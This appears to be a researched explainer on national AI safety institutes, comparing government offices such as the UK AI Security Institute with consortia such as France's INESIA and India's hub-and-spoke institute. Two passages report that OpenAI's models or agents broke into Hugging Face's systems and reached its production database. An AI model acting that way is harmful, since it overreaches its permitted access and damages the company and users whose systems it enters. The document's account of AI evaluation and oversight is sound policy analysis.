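# National AI safety bodies built as consortia of research institutions

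## What AI safety institutes do and the forms they take

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a state-backed body that studies and tests advanced AI systems and works to reduce their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and about a dozen governments now have one or take part in international work as if they did. The British body is called the AI Security Institute, the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the European Union gives the role to its AI Office, which is also a regulator. Researchers usually count all of them as AISIs despite their different names.

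The institutes differ more in how governments set them up. The British institute is an office inside government, with its own staff and budget. France, India and some other countries gave the role to a consortium, a group of existing universities, laboratories and public agencies that work under a shared name. With a consortium, the state doesn't have to build a new organisation or recruit scarce experts, but each member keeps its own staff, budget and priorities.

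### Frontier models and evaluations

Institutes mostly test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold for model size or the computing power used in training. Because the frontier moves as the technology advances, institutes have to test each new model. They also have to update their tests, since one that was hard last year may be too easy to reveal anything this year.

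An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or how it behaves, in relation to a stated risk. This link to a risk distinguishes it from an ordinary benchmark. For example, an evaluation might test whether a model programs well enough to help someone attack a hospital's computers, rather than just how well it programs.

A common test of whether a model can carry out cyber-attacks is based on "capture the flag", a training exercise in computer security. The evaluators build a small, isolated computer system with a deliberate flaw and hide a string of characters, the flag, behind that flaw. The model receives a goal, a command line and a limit on the number of steps it may take. It has to find the flaw, write code that exploits it and return the string. The testing software records a success if the string is correct. Because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail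 on the next, the evaluators run each challenge many times, at several levels of difficulty, and report a success rate for each level.

In May 2024, the UK institute published early results from tests of this kind on several unnamed language models. The models solved simple challenges at secondary-school level but struggled with university-level ones. Those results are now mainly of historical interest. In October 2026, ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* reported that a combination of OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and reached its production database.

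Even this simple test requires several things, which can come from different places. Someone has to decide which flaws matter and what counts as success, which a university laboratory can do well. Someone has to supply the computing power. The developer also has to let the evaluators use the model, preferably before release and sometimes with its safeguards switched off. Permission to test a model before the public can use it is called pre-release access, and a laboratory cannot obtain it through academic skill alone.

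### The Bletchley summit and the first institutes

AI safety institutes follow a model that began in Britain. In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to concentrate its work on the most advanced AI systems. It renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Governments at the summit, including China's, signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The United States announced its own institute there, and Japan followed in February 2024.

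In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) examined what these three institutes had in common. They found that all three were technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI but no general responsibility for AI policy, and they identified three functions.

Research, in their account, is mostly empirical work on what models can do and how to make them safer, and much of it consists of evaluations. The UK institute has also studied safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. Standards are guidelines and protocols that shape what companies and agencies do. The US institute's draft guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models, for example, advises on setting risk thresholds and preventing model theft. Cooperation is the institute's work connecting government, industry and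 researchers, and connecting governments with each other. Evaluations support all three functions by supplying findings for research, benchmarks for standards and a common language for talks between states.

Araujo and colleagues distinguished early institutes that develop new tests from those that mainly adopt tests developed elsewhere. They placed the UK and the US in the first group. They placed Japan in the second because its institute had announced that it would do no research and development of its own. At the time, only the UK had published substantial results from concrete evaluations. A country could evidently have an AISI without developing its own tests, which made it easier for later founders to consider other designs.

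None of the three had regulatory powers, so they could not order a company to hand over a model or to delay a release. Araujo and colleagues saw some advantage in this, because a small expert body without enforcement duties could avoid much of the procedure and political conflict that regulation brings. They also argued that being part of government still gave the institutes leverage, because a company that refused to cooperate might face binding rules later. The argument is plausible, but they presented this as a likely effect and did not measure it. If they are right, consortia have a problem, because a university department poses no such implied threat unless the state visibly backs it.

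In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with an AI safety institute or comparable body. By the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 there were ten, according to *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study of China's equivalent. The newer bodies tended to be coalitions of existing organisations, and the original concern with catastrophic risk had weakened. When France and India announced theirs in January 2025, neither country mentioned that advanced systems might become hard to control.

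The legal status of the institutes now varies more than it did. The EU's AI Office has always been different because it helps enforce a law, the AI Act. Under the act's timetable, the European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026. South Korea's framework act on AI, in force since January 2026, gives its institute a basis in statute, but that does not in itself give it the power to compel developers. The 2024 finding still holds in Britain.

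### The UK AI Security Institute as a government office

The UK institute is the usual standard of comparison for the others, and its parent department, name and budget have all changed since it opened. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and UK Parliament's written statement *AI Security Institute* (2025) linked mitigating AI risks to national security. For most of its existence, the institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Prime Minister Andy Burnham dissolved that department in a reorganisation that the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) set out on 22 July. According to Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*, the institute moves to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The Cabinet Office's press release of 12 October, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026),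 already carries the names of both the institute and the Cabinet Office. Descriptions that give DSIT as the parent, including the institute's own from earlier in the year, are out of date.

In June 2025 the law firm Osborne Clarke wrote in *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* (2025) that the institute would become an arm's length body, a public organisation that runs at some distance from ministers. A year later the institute still described itself as a research organisation within the department, so the separation had apparently not happened.

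The institute employs more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy, strategy and operations teams. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, and its senior scientists have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Eight days before the reorganisation, DSIT (2026) reported in an annual report that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers. The institute has priority use of public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion and directs more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers. These grants do not make it a consortium, because it chooses and funds the projects itself and could continue testing models if every grant ended.

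Published figures for the AI Security Institute's budget differ. Araujo and colleagues listed £100 million until 2030, which matches the initial sum the government announced for the taskforce in 2023. Other accounts give £50 million a year. The institute itself gives the current figure as £66 million per financial year, which fits reasonably well with the government's multi-year spending plan of June 2025. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported £240 million for the institute within a £2 billion settlement for AI, and the Henry Royce Institute's *Spending Review 2025* dates that settlement to the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30, so the institute's share would average £60 million a year. In October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) added £120 million without stating the period, so the annual budget is about to rise by an unknown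 amount.

Despite these resources, the institute cannot require a developer to do anything. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) rate its first three years highly but note that it has no legal power to compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill. They describe its operating model as under threat. ITPro reports that the institute has "once again" received American models before release, which implies that the supply had been interrupted.

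In November 2026, a House of Commons committee recommended a bill to create a separate regulator with powers to require independent checks, pause dangerous training and block deployment, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The institute would still have no regulatory powers. It would supply technical evidence, ministers would decide what risks society should accept, and the regulator would enforce the limits.

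The British institute therefore sets a more modest standard for consortia than its reputation suggests. It is well funded and has a hundred specialists, but it still needs developers' permission to test their models. Its advantages over a group of universities are a single budget, a single management, and a position at the centre of government from which to request access.

### Four organisational forms

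AISIs take four forms, which differ in where the staff work and who holds the mandate.

Some AI safety institutes are government offices, which are part of a ministry or agency and have their own staff and budget. The UK, American and Japanese institutes take this form. Japan's is in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. Australia's government announced an institute in November 2025 and placed it in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

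A designated host is a single existing institute that the state names as its AISI. Singapore named the Digital Trust Centre, a university research centre, in May 2024. South Korea's institute comes closest to this form. It opened in November 2024 as a new unit inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large state-funded research organisation.

A consortium is a group of existing institutions that together perform, or claim to perform, the role of an AI safety institute (AISI) in place of a government office. Singer and colleagues classify Canada, France, India and China as consortia. The definition needs the words "claim to perform" because institutions can share a name and hold a launch event without testing anything together. Singer and colleagues describe the Chinese body, CnAISDA, as mainly representing the country abroad, although several of its members evaluate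 models separately. Canada is a borderline case because it has a small government office at the centre, with much of the research done outside it.

An attached consortium is a group of outside organisations that advises or assists a government office without replacing it. The leading example is the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which is easy to confuse with the French or Indian arrangement because of its name. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that houses the American institute, launched the consortium in February 2024 with more than 200 members, including universities, civil-society groups and most of the large AI developers. Members signed a research agreement with NIST and contributed expertise to its guidance through working groups on subjects such as capability evaluations and the labelling of synthetic content.

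The US institute was tiny compared with its consortium, with about a dozen staff and $10 million when Araujo and colleagues described it, but it held the mandate. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the institute to give the US government access to new models for testing. The agreements gave consortium members no right to see those models. The US would still have had an AISI without the consortium, whereas the French body would have no one to run tests if its members withdrew, only a name and a supervising office.

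The two forms also need different members. A developer such as OpenAI can usefully comment on draft guidance in an attached consortium, but in a consortium that replaces the office, it would help run the body that examines its own products. South Korea also has an attached consortium, which had 24 companies, universities and research institutes at its launch, so the number of organisations around an institute is a poor guide to its form.

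The table gives the position in late 2026. The supervisor is the part of the state to which the body answers.

| Country | Body | Form | Supervisor | Members or host | Founded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Government office | Cabinet Office | Own staff | November 2023 |
| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Government office with an attached consortium | Department of Commerce, through NIST | Own staff; over 200 organisations in the consortium at launch | November 2023 (announced); consortium February 2024 |
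| European Union | AI Office | Government office that is also a regulator | European Commission | Own staff | Early 2024 |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Government office | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | Information-technology Promotion Agency | February 2024 |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Designated host | Infocomm Media Development Authority | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | May 2024 (designated) |
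| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Consortium around a small government office | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Research institute CIFAR; National Research Council | November 2024 |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | Designated host with an attached consortium | Ministry of Science and ICT | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | November 2024 |
| France | INESIA | Consortium | General Secretariat for Defence and National Security; Directorate General for Enterprise | Cybersecurity agency ANSSI; research institute Inria; testing laboratory LNE; digital-expertise unit PEReN | January 2025 |
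| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | Consortium | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Universities and other research institutions | January 2025 (announced) |
| China | CnAISDA | Consortium | Unclear; leaders claim government support | Tsinghua University, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and others | February 2025 |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | Government office | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Own staff | November 2025 (announced) |
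| Kenya | No separate testing body publicly known | None of the four | Ministry responsible for the digital economy | None | Joined the Network in November 2024 |

Kenya is in the table because it was a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network), through which these bodies cooperate. Its government joined without a known testing organisation of its own, so members evidently do not need to be able to test AI systems.

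Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found a similar pattern when they assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most countries were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical safety and evaluation, which suggests that founding an institute is easier than equipping one. An assessment based on public information will miss confidential testing, so it may understate what some offices can do.

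Some of the three functions are harder for a consortium to perform than others. Universities already do research on AI safety, and some public laboratories already write test methods and standards. Testing an unreleased model is harder to divide among members, because the developer has to trust everyone with access to it and the results have to be ready before the release. Speaking for a country abroad requires the members to agree on who speaks. The open question is which of an institute's tasks a consortium can perform, and under what conditions.

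## How a consortium is assembled and supervised

The founders of a consortium have to arrange the budget, lawyers and chain of command that a new office inside a ministry would inherit. They also need a founding act, members, a coordinator, a supervisor and a rule for making decisions, and they have to decide whether the consortium will be a legal entity. When France created its institute, INESIA, it settled some of these questions and left others open.

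### The founding choices

A consortium can be founded by a statute, a decree, a contract between its members or just a government announcement. A statute takes time to pass and to repeal. A government can make an announcement in a day, and its successor can let the consortium lapse without a vote. An announcement also places no new duties on the members, so the consortium depends on their goodwill or on powers the state already had over them.

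The state can select the members itself or invite institutions to apply. Selecting them is faster and favours bodies that officials already know and partly control. An open call reaches more laboratories, including ones with unusual skills, but gives the state less control over the people doing the work. The founders also have to decide whether to admit companies, including developers with a stake in the results.

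The coordinator assigns work and combines the results. Without one, two members may build the same test while nobody builds another that the country needs. If a member coordinates, it can give itself the best projects. If the supervisor coordinates, officials with few technical staff decide technical questions. A separate secretariat, such as the small government office at the centre of Canada's institute, avoids both problems, but it costs money and makes the consortium more like a government office.

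The supervisor's duties influence what the members work on. A security agency can share classified information about threats but tends to keep results secret. An economics ministry knows the companies but also wants them to grow. The choice of supervisor is not always public, and in China it is unclear which part of the state, if any, supervises CnAISDA.

Decision rules matter when members disagree, for example about whether to publish a poor result for a domestic company's model. If every member has to agree, any one of them can block publication. Majority voting removes that veto, but an outvoted member still controls its own staff and can give the work a low priority. Giving the supervisor a casting vote has the same weakness, because it settles the matter only for members that have to follow the supervisor's orders.

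### Legal personality

An organisation has legal personality if it can hold rights and duties in its own name, as a company or a university can. A consortium without legal personality cannot sign a contract, employ anyone, own equipment or take legal responsibility for data, so a member or the supervisor has to do each of these on its behalf.

Suppose a developer offers the consortium pre-release access to a model on condition that the testers keep the details confidential, and one member signs the agreement. Specialists at the other members cannot see the model until the developer extends the agreement to them or signs a separate one with each of their employers. If a tester then leaks something, the developer has a claim against whichever organisation signed, but not against the consortium.

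A specialist who wants to join the consortium has to apply to one of its members, accept that member's pay scale, and move to other work if that member's managers decide it. Data, such as a set of test questions about biological weapons, also have to be stored on some organisation's computers, and that organisation decides who may open them.

Government offices often lack legal personality too. The UK AI Security Institute has always been part of a department, which can sign agreements, hire staff and hold data for it. This causes little trouble because one legal person acts for the whole staff. The same is true of an institute with a designated host, where the university or research organisation acts for it. A consortium has more difficulty because its members are separate legal persons, and an agreement with one does not cover the others.

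One common remedy is a contract between the members that settles confidentiality, ownership of results and liability in advance, as partners in EU-funded research projects normally sign. The other is to create a new legal entity. In France, public bodies can form a *groupement d'intérêt public*, a joint organisation with its own budget and staff. But this requires a founding agreement, state approval, a governing body and accounts, which remove much of the speed and low cost that make a consortium attractive.

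### INESIA's members and supervisors

France announced INESIA, the *Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle*, on 31 January 2025, ten days before the Paris AI Action Summit. LeMagIT's *INESIA* (2025) traces the institute to the Seoul declaration of May 2024, whose signatories agreed to create a network of national institutes, and notes that France was among the few still without one that July. *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), from the government's Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, calls INESIA "a first in Europe", although the British institute was 14 months older and the EU's AI Office had opened in early 2024.

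According to the government's announcement in Decideo's *Le Gouvernement annonce la création de l’Institut national pour l’évaluation*, INESIA's task is to bring together the country's specialists in AI evaluation and security without creating a new legal structure. The announcement names four members as the leading specialists, which leaves room for others. All four are public bodies, and none is a university or a company.

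| Member | Legal position | Main expertise | Named projects in 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANSSI | State service within the SGDSN | Cybersecurity | Leads work on the security of AI products; detectors of AI-generated content |
| Inria | Public research institute with legal personality | Computer science research | Security of AI products |
| LNE | Public laboratory with legal personality | Measurement and testing | Security of AI products |
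| PEReN | Interministerial service, administered by the DGE | Technical help for digital regulators | Detectors of AI-generated content |

The members bring different experience. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, knows how attackers break into systems and how to certify products as secure. Inria supplies researchers who can develop new test methods. PEReN gives digital regulators the data science expertise they lack. LNE, the laboratory, reports more than 15 years of work on AI measurement and over 1,500 evaluations of systems for language, images and robotics (LNE, 2025). Many of those evaluations must predate today's general-purpose models, so the number is better evidence of skill in designing repeatable tests than of experience with frontier models.

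Two government bodies steer the institute: the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), acting for the prime minister, and the Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE), part of the economy ministry. They also act as its coordinator, since the announcement makes them responsible for structuring the members' work.

INESIA's two supervisors, the SGDSN and the DGE, each had a line of authority over one of its four members before it was created. LeMagIT notes that ANSSI belongs to the SGDSN and that the DGE manages PEReN's administration and finances, although PEReN answers jointly to the ministers for the economy, culture and digital affairs. The supervisors have less direct authority over the other two members, Inria and LNE. Inria answers to both the research ministry and the ministry for industry, so the SGDSN cannot direct it as it directs ANSSI and has to rely more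 on agreement and money.

This arrangement also partly makes up for INESIA's lack of legal personality. Inria and LNE can sign contracts in their own names, while ANSSI and PEReN sign as parts of the state. A developer that wanted all four to test its model would therefore have to contract with at least three legal persons. Inria has had bilateral agreements with the other three members for several years, but no agreement binding all four is publicly known.

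There is also no known rule for cases in which the two supervisors disagree, which could easily happen. If the members found a serious flaw in a French developer's model, the SGDSN might want to keep it secret while attackers could still exploit it, and the DGE might worry about the company's customers. Both would have reasons for silence, and the public has no rule it can cite that requires publication.

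Parliament can question INESIA's supervisors and sees them regularly. The economic affairs committee heard Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI and digital affairs, in January 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 41*, 2026). The defence committee heard Agnès Romatet-Espagne, the SGDSN's director for international, strategic and technological affairs, in May (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 71*, 2026). Both witnesses have much wider portfolios, however, so the committees have many subjects besides INESIA to cover with them.

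### The three missions and the work programme

The government gave INESIA three missions: to analyse systemic risks to national security, to support the regulation of AI, and to evaluate the performance and reliability of AI models. Systemic risks are those that could affect a whole society or economy, such as AI-assisted cyber-attacks on essential services. LNE describes the first mission as "securing advanced models", which sounds more like protecting the models. This may only be a difference in wording, but analysing systemic risks and protecting models need different experts.

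The consortium's programme, which appeared about a year after the launch, mixes the members across missions more than LeMagIT had expected. At the launch, LeMagIT thought they would divide the missions along existing lines, with ANSSI taking national security, PEReN regulation, and LNE and Inria the evaluation of performance. LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l’IA* (2026) describes the programme's eleven projects for 2026 and 2027, which fall into one group for each of the three missions and a fourth for shared work.

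Four projects support regulation. The first will provide evaluation tools for the national authorities, at least 16 of them, that enforce the EU's AI Act in France. In the second, the DGE holds quarterly meetings to update the members on how the act is being applied. ANSSI and PEReN run the third with help from Viginum, the state service that monitors foreign interference online. They are building an open-source reference library for testing detectors of AI-generated text, images, sound and video. A regulator could use the library to check whether a detector works as well as its seller claims.

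The fourth, SEPIA, concerns the security of AI products and has the clearest steps in the programme. ANSSI has led it since 2025, with Inria, LNE, the defence ministry's AI agency and the specialist laboratories that examine security products for certification. The partners first list the known attacks on AI systems, which they had already begun doing when the programme appeared. They then match the attacks with countermeasures and develop evaluations and penetration tests, in which a tester tries to break into a system with its owner's permission. Outside auditors will carry out these tests. According to LeMagIT, ANSSI will probably certify the auditors, which would extend its existing approach to cybersecurity to AI.

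A consortium with borrowed staff cannot test every AI product on the French market, but it can write a method that private auditors could apply to many of them. This design suits finished products better than frontier models, because auditors still need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

INESIA's work on systemic risks comes closest to what the British institute does. One project aims to give the state its own evidence on dangers such as offensive hacking and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. LeMagIT notes that outsiders mostly have to accept developers' own assessments of these dangers. The members plan to identify the most relevant research, assess methods of reducing the risks and assemble test data. Another project applies the same approach to agents, AI systems that carry out a series of actions with little supervision. A third concerns France's place in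 the Network.

INESIA plans open challenges on performance and reliability in which French and foreign teams attempt specific evaluation tasks, although the tasks were not yet clear in February 2026. The shared work includes an annual scientific meeting, monitoring of new research, and common software and hardware for evaluations, with datasets, test scripts and rankings of models and agents. If the members build this infrastructure, it will be the first important asset that belongs to the consortium in practice, although one member will have to be its legal owner.

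LeMagIT's main criticism is that the programme gave no public dates for its most important results. The programme names its projects and, in some cases, their leaders, but without dates readers cannot tell whether a project is late.

### Money and staff

INESIA has no publicly known budget or headcount of its own. Its members' employees work on its projects, and published figures do not separate their time on INESIA from their other work. There are therefore no French figures to compare with the British institute's 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

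LNE says that France 2030, the state's investment plan, supports INESIA, but gives no amount. The clearest figure dates from autumn 2026, when *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (LaLIST, 2026) reported that Inria was starting a €13.5 million research programme on the safety and reliability of AI systems, also under France 2030. Inria receives the money as the agency that manages national research programmes on digital technology. The notice does not mention INESIA, although the subject is the same, or state how many years the money has to last. Even if Inria spent all of it in one year, it would be less than a quarter of the British institute's annual budget.

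The supervisors' budgets are even less informative. A Sénat opinion on the SGDSN's funding for 2026 describes an overall rise of 6% in money and staff, in a year when ANSSI takes on new cybersecurity duties. Some of the increase may help INESIA, but the overall figure doesn't show how much.

### Does INESIA only relabel existing work?

Critics can argue that such a consortium merely renames what its members were already doing. INESIA is open to this objection because its four members existed before it, kept their own staff, and were already working together. *On the importance of a national AI strategy*, Inria's interview with two of its researchers and managers, Fabien Le Voyer and Karteek Alahari, describes more than a year of joint work on these subjects before the launch, in addition to the older bilateral agreements.

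Shortly after the Seoul declaration in May 2024, Inria and LNE signed a framework agreement for a programme called "Évaluation de l'IA", which was to guide research, create tests and set up the infrastructure to run them. Inria's €13.5 million programme of 2026 has the same name, which suggests that it continues the earlier one. If it does, the largest sum publicly linked to this field in France is going to a project that two INESIA members agreed on eight months before INESIA existed.

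In a second example, from the institute's first week, ANSSI presented a document on the cyber risks of AI systems on 7 February 2025 with 19 foreign partners and five French ones. The French partners included Inria, LNE and PEReN, as well as the data protection authority and the defence ministry's AI agency, which are not among INESIA's four named members. A text with so many signatories must have been in preparation before 31 January. The members evidently did not need a national institute to produce joint guidance or to bring in others when necessary.

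The argument for INESIA is that separate agreements do not provide an overall plan. Le Voyer and Alahari concede that it created no new entity but say it lets the members follow a common strategy and gives France something to contribute to the Network. A single name should also help outsiders such as regulators, who could take a question about testing to INESIA. Previously, they had to know which of four organisations had the right specialist.

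INESIA's record partly supports the claim about strategy. Its programme for 2026 and 2027 assigns work across the members, gives ANSSI the lead on product security and commits the group to common infrastructure. Bilateral agreements would not easily produce these decisions, since each agreement covers only two organisations. But the programme took a year to write, and SEPIA was already running by then. A project is evidence for INESIA only if the members would not have done it anyway. So far the shared infrastructure and the work on agents look like the best candidates, though neither had a public delivery date.

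The claim about a single point of contact is weaker. When France and Germany agreed on 17 July 2026 to cooperate more closely on evaluating advanced models, the French participants included INESIA, the SGDSN and the DGE, according to Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* (2026). German officials therefore still had at least three French bodies they could contact. Alliancy also called INESIA a "future" institute almost 18 months after its launch. That may be a journalist's mistake, but the same mistake seems unlikely for the British institute. The agreement described no specific projects or funding.

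Inria's chief executive, Bruno Sportisse, has since made a different case for the work. In Alliancy's *L’Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau dans l’urgence*, from November 2026, he argues that developers will find it worthwhile to talk to French evaluators only if France has its own tests and scientific credibility. He presents Inria's part in INESIA as evidence of a lasting change in public research. His argument explains why France should pay for good evaluations, but not why it needs a consortium, since Inria could build the tests under its own name. The tests would strengthen the case for INESIA if its other members used them too, or if developers gave the group access that they had refused to Inria alone.

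On the public evidence, the objection describes INESIA's first year fairly well. The programme of early 2026 gave the members a common direction, at least on paper, and some members take part in the Network's tests. But the members have not yet produced a substantial result that required all four of them.

### Russia's consortium

Russia has a body with a similar purpose, the Consortium for Research on the Security of AI Technologies, which reportedly dates from 2024. The best public description is in *Безопасность искусственного интеллекта* ("The Security of Artificial Intelligence"), a presentation by Shoitov (2025), an official of the Ministry of Digital Development. The presentation covers AI in government systems and critical infrastructure, with little on frontier models.

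The consortium tests AI systems that regional governments use. A region first signs a contract and a confidentiality agreement, then fills in the consortium's questionnaire. The consortium's specialists draw up a list of possible threats, and the region either hands over the system for testing at a dedicated site or gives them access to it. The specialists then recommend fixes, test them, and repeat the process if new threats appear. The first pilots covered speech recognition in Novosibirsk, video recognition in Sakhalin, and two systems in Tatarstan, one of them a generative model called GosPrompt. One participant, the security company Gazinformservice, had produced a catalogue of 61 threats and 141 available solutions for software that uses machine learning.

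A ministry official presented this work, and the state's Academy of Cryptography supplied material for it, which suggests close ties to the government. But in the slides, Shoitov does not name a supervisor, list all the members or say who signs the contracts with the regions. In *Безопасная разработка технологий ИИ* ("Secure Development of AI Technologies"), another presentation from the same month, Padaryan (2025) lists the ministry, the academy, universities, a bank and several security companies in a working group under the Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences. Gazinformservice belongs to both this group and the consortium, but one shared participant does not show that the group is part of the consortium. Russia may well have a consortium under close state supervision, but unlike France it has not made clear who supervises it.

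## How work and money reach the member institutions

All four members of France's INESIA are public bodies with their own budgets, and one of its supervisors can give orders to ANSSI. A government that wants safety work from universities and outside laboratories usually has to pay for it, in one of three ways. It can commission projects by naming a problem and choosing an organisation to work on it. It can fund research grants, for which researchers propose their own questions. Or it can give core funding to a single host institute, which covers the institute's general running costs and leaves it to plan its own work.

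India mainly commissions projects, Canada relies heavily on grants and Singapore funds a host.

### India's debate over another regulator

Before India had an AI safety institute, its officials, companies and researchers disagreed about whether it should have one. According to *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (Chaudhuri, 2024), an essay for the think tank Carnegie India, supporters thought an Indian institute could speak for developing countries while richer ones were writing the global norms. They also wanted it to provide AI testing skills that the government lacked.

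Sceptics among companies and policymakers feared another bureaucracy. Several Indian ministries already had views on regulating AI, and companies expected one more office to deal with. Some sceptics also suspected that India was considering an institute only because Western governments wanted it to.

Chaudhuri attributed much of this scepticism to a belief that the existing institutes were essentially rule-making bodies. That belief was wrong about the first three, since none could order a company to do anything. The worry still had some basis, because ministries can later turn an adviser's tests into requirements. Chaudhuri proposed leaving regulation to the ministries and basing the new body in a leading technical university or an innovation hub, with links to groups elsewhere. He added that it didn't need to be called an institute.

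In December 2024 the opposition politician Derek O'Brien asked in the upper house of parliament whether the institute would be "an advisor and not a regulator", and how the government would select its members. In the written reply, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), the minister described the government's wider AI programme and said that officials had consulted industry, academics and civil society about the institute's design, but he answered neither question.

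The government has since kept regulation and policy advice largely separate from the institute. Its AI governance guidelines of November 2025 rely mostly on existing laws and regulators. In April 2026 the ministry created two bodies, a group to coordinate policy between ministries and an expert committee to advise on it (Mint, *AI governance*). So the sceptics' fear has not come true, but the argument about regulation has returned in another form. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the testing specialist Srinivas Padmanabhuni called for an independent regulator that could delay unsafe releases (Shinde, 2026, *As AI agents grow more autonomous, India faces a safety-regulation test*). In October the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on regulating AI (Hindustan Times, 2026, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*).

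### The Indian hub and its partners

The IndiaAI Safety Institute belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, a national programme worth about ₹104 billion that the cabinet approved in March 2024. A division of the electronics ministry, also called IndiaAI, runs the mission. Most of the money goes to computing power and building Indian models. Safety comes under a part called Safe and Trusted AI.

Vaishnaw announced the institute in January 2025 with a "hub and spoke" design. The hub is in the IndiaAI Mission, and the spokes are universities, research bodies and companies that join the institute and take up projects. According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), so many organisations are involved because the institute is supposed to work with Indian data and take account of the country's social and linguistic diversity.

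On 9 May 2025, IndiaAI opened a call for these partners and explained how the hub would recruit and use them. Applicants show their expertise in AI and propose areas where they could help. Universities, public research bodies, companies, start-ups, trusts and government agencies can apply, alone or together, but each may submit only one proposal. Each partner the institute selects sets up a dedicated "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell" inside its own organisation. The institute gives the cell a scope of work that fits its expertise and proposal, which it can adjust as needs change. The money comes as grant-in-aid, a government payment for a stated purpose with conditions attached.

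This plan differs from ordinary project funding in its use of cells. When an ordinary project ends, the team moves on, and the government has to hold another competition to commission more work. A cell is supposed to remain in place, so the hub could give it a second task directly. For example, if a new model were unusually good at Hindi and Tamil, the hub could ask two cells with the right linguists to test it that month.

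The plan leaves the hub with two problems. A cell's staff still work for the partner, which may prefer that they publish papers. Companies can also apply, so a developer could become a partner, and the hub would then have to keep that developer's cell out of any test of the developer's models.

### What the Indian institute had delivered by late 2026

IndiaAI extended the deadline for partners by a month, to 9 July 2025. No list of the chosen partners, and no payment to any of them, is publicly known.

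Sources disagree on whether the institute has been established. IndiaAI's call for partners and Shinde's report of September 2026 both describe it as already established. But in July 2026 the junior minister Jitin Prasada told the lower house of parliament that it was still "being established", according to the news agency ANI's report *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026). The ministry had advertised for a director only that May. In October Sudeep Shrivastava, the mission's chief operating officer, said the mission would add projects after the institute was formally constituted (Ayush, *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*, 2026). Prasada and Shrivastava are in a better position to know. By October the institute appears to have had a name, a design and a set of projects, but no director and no formal existence.

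Shrivastava said there were 13 projects. The mission had selected eight of them by December 2024, before it announced the institute. They include a project at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur on machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model. The National Institute of Technology in Raipur is working on bias in health care systems. Civic Data Labs is building ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit for auditing algorithms. Track-LLM, a framework for testing the governance of large language models, comes from the university Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham and the Telecommunication Engineering Center. The center also takes part in two other projects.

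The other five projects came from a second call, which opened on 10 December 2024 and drew more than 400 proposals (Press Information Bureau, 2025). IndiaAI announced the winners in October 2025. Their projects cover fake voices, forged signatures and video, gender bias in language models for agriculture, and tools for penetration testing of generative AI (Sakshi Post, *IndiaAI selects 5 projects to advance safe and trusted AI in country*). In one of them, IIT Mandi works with the forensic service of the state of Himachal Pradesh, which presumably has real forgeries to test the software on.

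It is harder to establish what the 13 projects have delivered. Elets eGov's *India to roll out four responsible AI solutions on AIKosh this September* (2025) reports that in June 2025 Kavita Bhatia, then the mission's chief operating officer, promised that four tools would go onto the government platform AIKosh between September and December. It is unclear whether all four appeared on schedule. Ayush also quotes Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, which takes part in two of the 13 projects. Vatsa complained that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark".

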